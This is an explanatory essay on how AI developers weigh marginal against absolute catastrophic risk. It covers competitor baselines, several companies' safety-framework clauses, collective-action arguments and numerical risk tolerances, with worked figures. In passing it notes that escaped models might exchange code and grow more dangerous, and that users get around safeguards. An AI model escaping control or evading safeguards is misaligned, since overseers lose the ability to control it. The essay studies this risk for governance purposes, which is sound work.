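A town considering a nuclear waste storage site can compare life with the site to life without it. AI developers face a harder comparison because several of them are releasing similar models. A criminal who can't get help from one company's model may get it from another's, so withholding a model may not remove the danger.

Many developers therefore look at *marginal risk*, the difference in risk between the world with a given model and the world they compare it with, called the *baseline*. *Absolute risk*, by contrast, is the total risk present. A figure for marginal risk means little unless the developer also states the baseline.

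### One model and four baselines

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. With the model on the market, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.50% a year. The table shows the chance of an attack in four baseline worlds and how much the model adds to that chance in each. All figures are invented.

| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack | Marginal risk of the new model |
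|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 0.10% | 0.40 points |
| Only models from 2023 | 0.12% | 0.38 points |
| Nothing better than the developer's previous model | 0.30% | 0.20 points |
| Competitors' current models, but not the new one | 0.48% | 0.02 points |

The absolute risk after release is 0.50% in every row, but the marginal risk is 20 times as large in the first row as in the last. The developer could truthfully say that its model makes an attack five times as likely as in a world without AI, or that it raises the existing risk by about 4%.

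The right baseline depends on who is deciding, because a baseline is another option the decider could choose. A developer acting alone can't bring about a world without AI, so the last row is the most relevant to its decision. A government that could stop every developer from releasing anything better than last year's models should look at a larger figure.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes measuring marginal risk as generally sensible. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to calculate the absolute risk from past cases. It is easier to compare how far one group of novices gets with a model and how far another gets with only a search engine.

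But they consider it unusual to use competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The French GAMAB rule also compares a new railway system with an existing one, but a public authority has normally approved the existing system, which may not be true of a competitor's AI model.

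A single policy can use more than one baseline. One capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would have to recruit if, for example, only the best models of 2023 were available. This keeps the threshold from rising as competitors improve. But Anthropic may also consider what competitors' current models can do when it decides whether to go ahead with a model.

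### What other developers' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table shows the policies five of them had at the time, and the sixth was Anthropic.

| Developer | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
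|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including models anyone can download | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
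| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a threshold |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and attached the most conditions. It has to confirm rigorously that a competitor has released or developed such a model, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

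Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the provision on security. Amazon's wording doesn't mention competitors' models, though "existing tools" could include them.

Once a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI compares it with what competitors have released, so the public should learn of any safeguard it relaxes as a result. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, while deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. If the comparison keeps a model below the threshold, the company has nothing to announce because it has no safeguard to relax.

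Another problem with Meta's test is that it counts a model as critical only if an attack would not happen without that particular model. If two companies each release a model that is sufficient for the same attack, the attack doesn't depend on either one, so the test, read literally, would classify neither as critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

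The case for these clauses is that a safeguard may achieve little if attackers can use another model. Safeguards also take money and time. If a safeguard prevents no harm, the company could do more good by spending the money on one that does.

### Anthropic's changes from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, mentioned competitors only in connection with an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI would help stop it. Anthropic would do so only after consulting governments.

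In the October 2024 version, Anthropic went much further, saying it might lower its safeguards if a competitor posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

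This clause was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That sounds like a fixed limit. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that many people took the implied promise to pause as binding. They say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

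#### The collective-action argument

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

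Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards as its own commitment, while protection against theft by the best-resourced governments became a recommendation to the industry. Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and might lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

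They were unhappy with the change at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate.

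#### Risk Reports and approval by the board

The new policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Under version 3.4, effective from July 2026, each report covers the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small. Readers should therefore learn about both the 0.50% and the 0.02 points in the first example, although Anthropic may express them in words.

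If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it has to explain four more things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits would come from continuing;
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to oversee its public mission, must approve it too. This makes it harder to invoke marginal risk casually, though the directors also have reasons to care about the company's commercial success.

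#### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 also includes three commitments for particular competitive situations. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research or dramatically speeding up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
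| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays if needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for competitors who are close behind and have weak safeguards. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it does not promise to delay in that case.

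*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, and the company was still evaluating the implications.

### Three things a developer has to establish

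According to Williams and colleagues, a developer who wants to relax its safeguards because of a competitor must establish that the competitor's model has reached the relevant threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. If the developer is 80% sure of each and its doubts are unrelated, it is only about 51% sure of all three.

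#### The competitor's abilities

Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. In August 2026 the company reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, the level required to meet its research threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

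If experts with private data can't settle such a question, a competitor will find it even harder. It may have to rely on press releases and test scores that exaggerate the model's abilities or aren't comparable with the competitor's own results. Companies could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Without such tests, a company might overestimate a competitor's model and relax its own safeguards for no good reason.

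#### The competitor's safeguards

A competitor may keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them. Outsiders can see that a model refuses a request, but they may not know what the developer did before release to remove dangerous knowledge, or how it monitors users afterwards. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. A company that looks only for its own method could wrongly conclude that the competitor has no safeguards.

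Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. Companies may also be biased toward believing that their competitors are careless, because acting on that belief can save them money.

#### The effect on total risk

The company also has to decide how large an increase in total risk is "meaningful", a word OpenAI's clause doesn't define. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, even an increase of 0.02 percentage points in its annual probability adds an expected loss of $200 million a year.

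If a company removes its safeguards because a competitor has already released an unsafe model, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, but only 20 know about the unsafe model and have the equipment to run it. If a company with a famous, easy-to-use product removes its safeguards too, all 100 can get help.

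The two models may also be good at different things. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the software for it. In that case, the second unsafe model increases the danger even from the 20 people who already had the first.

### Why total risk can rise anyway

#### More users

Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model. Suppose a type of unsafe medical advice kills one in a million users each year unless a company protects against it. If a competitor with 10 million users has no protection, about ten people will die each year. If a company with 100 million users drops its own protection to match, about 100 more will die each year. Those deaths would not have happened anyway, because these users were never going to use the competitor's model.

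Each additional unsafe model may also increase the risk of losing control of one. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one of two independent models does so is nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

#### Small steps

Marginal increases can accumulate. Suppose five developers each make four releases a year, and each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The total increase is

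5 × 4 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points

after one year, and 10 points after five years if nothing else changes. If every developer regards an increase of less than 0.5 points as acceptable, nobody will stop any of the 100 releases. Even a developer that adds up its own releases over a year will find an increase of only 0.4 points.

Because the competitor baseline rises with every release, it hides this increase. A baseline fixed in 2023 would reveal it. It would also show the full increase if a developer split one release that added 0.6 points into six that added 0.1 each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the problem "risk creep".

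#### A race to the bottom

If developers compare themselves with the least careful competitor, that competitor sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits the damage, but perhaps not by much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could meet this condition by stopping 51%. Most of the protection would then depend on how strictly the company judged whether the change increased total risk.

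### A small share of an intolerable total

Some critics reject marginal analysis altogether. They argue that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is equally careless. This is a good objection to the excuse that everyone else is doing it, but the second laboratory would also be unacceptable under marginal analysis. If the risks are independent, it raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so it adds almost as much risk as it would if it were the only one.

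The marginal figure becomes misleading when one disaster is likely even without the extra developer. In an online exchange about this objection, a commenter imagined three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever succeeds first determines what happens, and has only a 10% chance of having made the AI safe. A safe AI would prevent dangerous ones from appearing later. With three developers the total risk is

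(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

The table repeats the calculation for one and two.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

If any one of the three developers withdrew, the risk of extinction would fall by only 2.88 points. The three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, which leaves out the other 80.64 points because no developer can remove them by withdrawing alone. A regulator who approved all three developers because each added less than 3 points would therefore be accepting an 89% chance of extinction.

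The gap can appear at much lower levels of risk if developers share a weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a training method they all use has a flaw that would lead any one of them to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 5% whether there is one developer or three, so each of the three adds nothing to the risk from the other two.

Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill even without exposure there. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway, because otherwise none of them would be held responsible for an illness they caused together.

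### Whether the argument is sound

The competitor argument is sound for a single developer who can't affect what the others do. In the first example, withholding the model would prevent only 0.02 points of risk, and the developer should compare that reduction with the benefits it would give up. The first row of that table shows how dangerous AI has become, but the developer can't bring about the world in that row by cancelling one release.

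The answer changes if competitors respond. Suppose one of the three developers withdraws, and there is a 25% chance that a second follows. The first withdrawal cuts the risk by 2.88 points. The second would cut it by another 14.4 points, so a 25% chance of it adds 3.6 points to the expected reduction. The total is 6.48 points, more than twice the reduction from the first withdrawal alone.

The response could also make withdrawal harmful. Suppose the developer that leaves was doing safety research the others relied on, and without it their chance of making the AI safe falls from 10% to 5%. The total risk with two developers is then

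0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%

which is higher than the 89.28% with all three. This is essentially Anthropic's case against pausing alone. It depends on the claim that the company makes its competitors noticeably safer, so the claim needs evidence.

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that competitors copy responsible practices when they see that those practices attract recruits, though he has an obvious interest in believing this. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, a downside that a comparison with competitors' existing models would leave out.

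If competitors can copy good practices, Anthropic can't treat their behaviour as completely fixed when it considers a pause. Still, they may copy only practices that demand little of them, and not a long delay. In November 2026 Amodei announced a short delay at Anthropic, which had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that this is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such small gaps would also make it hard for Anthropic to claim the clear lead that triggers its strongest promise to delay.

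Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much smarter than humans AI should become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The timing doesn't show that Anthropic's delay caused the proposal, and the proposal was not itself a delay by OpenAI.

The argument is also incomplete if developers could act together. Any one of the three would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points by withdrawing alone, but if all three stopped, they would remove the entire 89.28%. At that level of danger, each might need little more than confidence that the others would stop, because even a developer working alone would face a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff. If the risk were 1% and the profits enormous, a company might want to continue whatever the others did, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties.

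People disagree about whether such an agreement is a real option. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He prefers American legislation that would slow development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

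A developer can't settle that dispute by calculating its own marginal risk. But it can include a joint delay among the options it compares, estimate how much risk the delay would remove, and say how likely it thinks an agreement is. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to describe its efforts to encourage regulation when it relies heavily on marginal risk. An estimate of a joint delay's effect would help governments judge how hard to pursue one.

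## What a numerical tolerance for AI risk can and cannot do

If every developer adds some risk and judges its own addition to be small, nobody decides how large the total may become. A *numerical tolerance* would set a limit in advance by stating the highest chance of a given harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Aviation already has one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American guidance that failures preventing a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Researchers have proposed numbers for AI too, but these would apply to quite different things.

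### What the proposals would govern

Koessler and colleagues want developers to state how much a model may raise the chance of a particular harm, such as criminals using it to cause a given amount of economic damage, but they left the amounts blank. Unlike a capability threshold, such a number applies to the harm itself. A developer could also use the same unit for different dangers. Without a common unit, it may set its thresholds for hacking and biology at very different levels of risk and not notice.

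But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so they recommend using the number mainly to set capability thresholds, which then guide decisions about particular models. Suppose a developer will accept an added risk of 10 in a million a year. It estimates that a model adds 2 in a million if it can only explain textbook biology, and 40 in a million if it can guide a novice step by step. The developer would set its capability threshold at step-by-step guidance and look for safeguards that cut the added risk by at least three-quarters. It could still depart from the result if it had good reason to doubt the estimates.

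Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, discuss what AI risk thresholds should cover and how to measure them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, include discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They offer guidance on setting thresholds with margins of safety, but don't set the thresholds themselves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticize developers' cyber thresholds for depending on words like "meaningful" and treating danger as yes-or-no. One developer, Magic, does give a number, a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure, but that doesn't measure the chance of a successful attack.

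In *CENTRY* (2026), Banerjee and Raju propose a *risk budget* for a single AI system after release. They divide the system's expected harm among its data, its hardware and the model itself, and set a limit for each. If the estimated harm from one component rises too far, the system changes how it uses that component. They admit that they divide the harm this way for convenience, since the components affect one another.

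| Proposal | What the number measures | What it would govern |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Chance and severity of a harm | Mainly where to set capability thresholds |
| Raman and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harms in eight categories | When to treat a model's risk as intolerable |
| Jackson and colleagues | Probability of cyber harms | When to monitor or restrict a model |
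| Banerjee and Raju | Expected harm from data, hardware and model | How one system runs after release |

None of the four says how much risk the whole industry may create or how companies should share it.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to an official rule on accepting AI risk. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories have to apply acceptance criteria to their models and leave a safety margin. If the risk is still unacceptable after safeguards, the developer has to add more safeguards, halt the release or recall the model. A developer that goes ahead has to explain why in a report on the model.

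The margin has to allow for three kinds of error. A model may improve after the assessment, the tests may not bring out everything it can do, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer's tolerance is 20 in a million, and it thinks that its tests could miss half the risk and that users getting around the safeguards could double the total. It should then go ahead only if its estimate is 5 in a million or less. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out such margins.

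The Code leaves the developer to choose the tolerance and defend it. It accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, and its example of a numerical estimate has X and Y in place of the probability and the damage in euros.

A numerical tolerance is partly compatible with the view that acceptability depends on the options. A developer that has to choose between more safeguards, a halt and a recall is at least considering several options. But the developer can satisfy an acceptance criterion without asking whether another option would be better. A model that passes with a risk of 4 in a million may still be a poor choice if two weeks' work would reduce the risk to 1 in a million.

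### How far developers state a tolerance

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

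All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating a tolerance that outsiders could verify. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. These companies describe the harms they want to prevent. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. But they don't say how likely such a harm would have to be before they refused to go ahead. Almost none of the twelve described seeking outside advice or public input on what the tolerance should be.

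The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on the researchers' judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't cover the Risk Reports introduced in 2026. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present but didn't judge whether it was good, so a company could do well on the criterion for a numerical tolerance by announcing one that was far too high.

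The frameworks also contain little guidance on combining risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually judge each danger separately. If a company allowed a risk of up to 10 in a million for each of four dangers, and its model's risk was 8 in a million for each, the model would pass every test even though its total risk was about 32 in a million.

### Where the estimates come from

To apply a numerical tolerance, a developer would need a risk estimate to compare with it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that researchers have applied to nine kinds of cyber risk. Analysts pick a typical attack, break it into steps, and estimate how often each step succeeds without AI. Then they use test scores and expert opinion to estimate how much AI changes each step, and combine the results.

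Here is an invented example. Fifty gangs each attack 20 small firms a year with *phishing*, or fraudulent emails that trick staff into letting them in. One attack in 20 succeeds and costs the firm $1 million, so the expected loss is

50 × 20 × 5% × $1 million = $50 million a year

Suppose a new model lets each gang attack 30 firms and succeed 6% of the time. The expected loss rises by $40 million to $90 million. If the tolerance is an increase of $50 million, the model passes.

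Suppose the experts could be wrong by a third in either direction about both figures. The gangs may then attack anywhere from 20 to 40 firms each and succeed between 4% and 8% of the time. The loss with the model could be anywhere from $40 million to $160 million, so the model could lower the loss by as much as $10 million or raise it by as much as $110 million. The tolerance can't settle the matter when the estimate is this uncertain.

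Jackson and colleagues recommend *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that an analyst can update as evidence arrives. In the phishing example, suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that the model writes emails as well as an expert criminal. Attacks succeed 8% of the time if it does and 5% if it doesn't, so the average success rate is 5.6%. The analysts then run a test that a model with this skill passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 15% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the skill becomes

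(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 60%

and the average success rate rises to 6.8%. With 30 attacks by each gang, the added loss goes from $34 million to $52 million, so one test result takes the model over the tolerance.

The network makes the reasoning easy to check, but it doesn't improve the inputs. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would use experts' estimates, weighted by how confident the experts are. Confident experts can still be wrong, as the engineers who predicted the height of the embankment near Boston were. Phishing is common enough that analysts can use data from real attacks to correct a bad estimate within months. Nobody has comparable records for a loss of control over AI, so an estimate of that risk could stay wrong for years.

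### Sharing out an industry limit

Suppose governments decide that all frontier models together may add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Five developers each release four models a year. If every release gets an equal share, each may add

0.0001 ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.000005

or five in a million.

A clean record could not show that developers were meeting this limit. If each release has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe and the releases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *N* releases is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound on the risk. To bring the bound down to five in a million, the industry would need

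3 ÷ 0.000005 = 600,000

releases without a catastrophe. At 20 a year, that would take 30,000 years. Ten good years would only rule out risks above about 1.5% per release, which is 3,000 times the permitted share.

Developers would therefore have to rely on models of the risk, though they could test parts of those models. If 3,000 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the same rule puts the safeguard's failure rate below 0.1%. This estimate holds only if real attackers try the same kinds of things as the testers, but a determined attacker will look for something the testers missed.

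The equal shares would also let a developer double its permitted risk by making eight releases instead of four. A yearly allowance of 20 in a million for each company would prevent this, but a sixth company would then either push the total above the limit or force the other five to accept smaller allowances.

Equal shares also don't reflect the benefits of each release. One model might add 8 in a million to the risk and greatly speed up the search for new medicines, while another adds 4 and writes slightly better advertisements. The rule would allow the advertisements and block the medicines. Governments could let companies trade their allowances, as the United States did with sulphur dioxide from power stations. But no instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe the way one in a chimney can measure sulphur dioxide, so a company could make money by underestimating its risk and selling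 the allowance it claimed not to need.

Dividing a risk limit less finely can leave room for better options. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and almost no risk from gas or blast passes the new rule. It would have failed the old one, although it is safer than a launch that just met all three limits.

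Someone also has to choose the total, and other industries offer little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference.

### Four uses of a number

A developer or regulator can use the same figure, such as five in a million, in at least four ways:

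- as a *fixed limit*, so that no release may exceed it;
- as a *trigger for review*, so that a higher estimate makes someone look at the decision again;
- as an *advance commitment*, in which a developer says what it will do at that level before it knows how its next model will perform;
- as a *record*, which states the risk of an option the developer has already chosen.

A fixed limit fits least well with the view that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the options. Suppose a model already on the market carries a risk of 9 in a million, and its developer wants to replace it with one that carries 6. A limit of 5 on new releases would block the replacement and leave people with the more dangerous model. The regulator could avoid this by applying the limit to every model in use, but it would have to consider what customers would do without either model. The ethical case for limits still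 stands, but regulators can't use a limit to decide close cases without better risk estimates than anyone has now.

The argument hardly weakens the case for using a threshold to trigger a review, because the trigger only requires people to compare the options. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer whose risk estimate crosses the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could be allowed to veto the release. The developer might also have to run further tests, perhaps with outside experts. A false alarm then uses some time and money but doesn't automatically stop a good model. However, nobody has to review risks below the threshold, even those that would be easy to remove, so the threshold should be fairly low.

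A numerical tolerance can also serve as an advance commitment, if people choose it by comparing policies. A developer might reasonably decide that "delay any model above 20 in a million until an outside panel has reviewed it" is a better policy than deciding each case under pressure. But a commitment that is easy to change does little to bind the developer. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds when it was released in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Similarly, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example, and the company replaced it with one that referred only to "substantially accelerating" that research. Either company may have had good technical reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear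 justification for such changes. The changes were easy to spot because the earlier versions contained numbers.

When a developer records the estimated risk of the option it judged best, it is recording acceptable risk as Fischhoff and colleagues defined it. Outsiders can use the record to ask whether the choice made sense, and the developer can compare its estimate with what happens later. The record becomes misleading if next year's managers treat it as permission to take the same risk for other purposes. If a company accepted a risk of 5 in a million because the alternative was to leave hospitals open to attack, that decision doesn't justify accepting the same risk for a better video generator.

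### What a defensible number has to state

A figure of 20 in a million could mean many different things by itself. The table lists what a company would need to add, using an invented example of a cyberattack that kills at least 1,000 people.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Options compared | Full release, restricted release, six months' delay, no release |
| Baseline | The company keeps its present models on sale and releases nothing new |
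| Period | Harm within three years of release, given as a yearly average |
| Unit | All of this company's releases in one year |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly hospital patients, including in countries where the model isn't sold |
| Uncertainty | Average estimate 8 in a million, plausible range 1 to 60 |
| Review date | In six months, or after any serious incident |

The options have to come first, because without them a reader can't tell whether the risk was worth taking or easy to avoid. The baseline matters because the figure is an increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues advise giving that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

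They also suggest that a twelve-month period might suit a company's business cycle, but warn that it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. A company could meet a one-year limit with a model that was most dangerous in its third year.

Readers need to know the unit to judge whether they can add the figures together. If five companies each kept their risk to 20 in a million a year, together they would stay within the industry limit of one in 10,000 a year. If they instead applied 20 in a million to every release, and each made four releases a year, the total could be four times that limit.

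Even a small total expected loss can be serious for the people who bear it. A 20-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 0.02 deaths a year. Spread over everyone in the world, that is far too small for anyone to notice. But if all the victims would come from one group of 10,000 hospital patients, each patient faces an average risk of death of two in a million a year, which is twice the upper limit of Britain's "broadly acceptable" region.

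The statement of uncertainty should also say which estimate counts. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 200 in a million because they have misunderstood the model. The most likely value is 1, but the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.9

in a million. The model passes a limit of 20 on the most likely value and fails on the average. The average is the better choice because it includes the unlikely case that causes most of the expected harm.

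A review date is necessary because the world changes even if the model doesn't. Jackson and colleagues recount that in early 2025 a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and had attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A January estimate that assumed a human would direct every step would have been out of date before the end of the year.

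### Why an imperfect number can still be worth having

Developers accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Koessler and colleagues think setting a numerical limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to excuse a risk afterwards. Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds, and would rather err on the side of safety than wait for better data.

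Even a crude estimate can separate the very dangerous models from the fairly safe ones. Suppose a company reviews any model whose estimated risk reaches 5 in a million, and its estimates may be ten times too high or too low. A model with a true risk of one in 1,000 will get an estimate of at least 100 in a million, so the company will always review it, while a model with a true risk of 0.1 in a million will never be reviewed. Mistakes are possible only when the true risk is between 0.5 and 50 in a million, and in that range a mistaken review does little damage. If the company promised only to "sufficiently minimize" risk, it wouldn't be committed to reviewing even a model with a true risk of one in 1,000.

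This argument fails if the estimate leaves out an entire path to disaster, since the error could then be much larger than a factor of ten. It also assumes that the analysts are trying to be accurate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack so that no assessor controls the final result. Both would help, though a company could still choose assessors it expected to be optimistic.

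Ziosi and colleagues also worry that numbers hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. Some harms, such as discrimination and violations of human rights, are hard to express as a probability and a loss, and a company that managed only what it could count might neglect them. These are good reasons to publish a range and to keep written judgements for harms that are hard to quantify. They are weaker reasons for giving no number for deaths or economic damage, because a reader learns more from "1 to 60 in a million" than from "low".

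Companies may still prefer the vaguer wording. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation is unclear. Publishing a number makes a violation easier to prove, so a developer that does so is more exposed to fines than a competitor that promises "appropriate" safeguards. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same kind of statement from every developer. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI, but encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds now.
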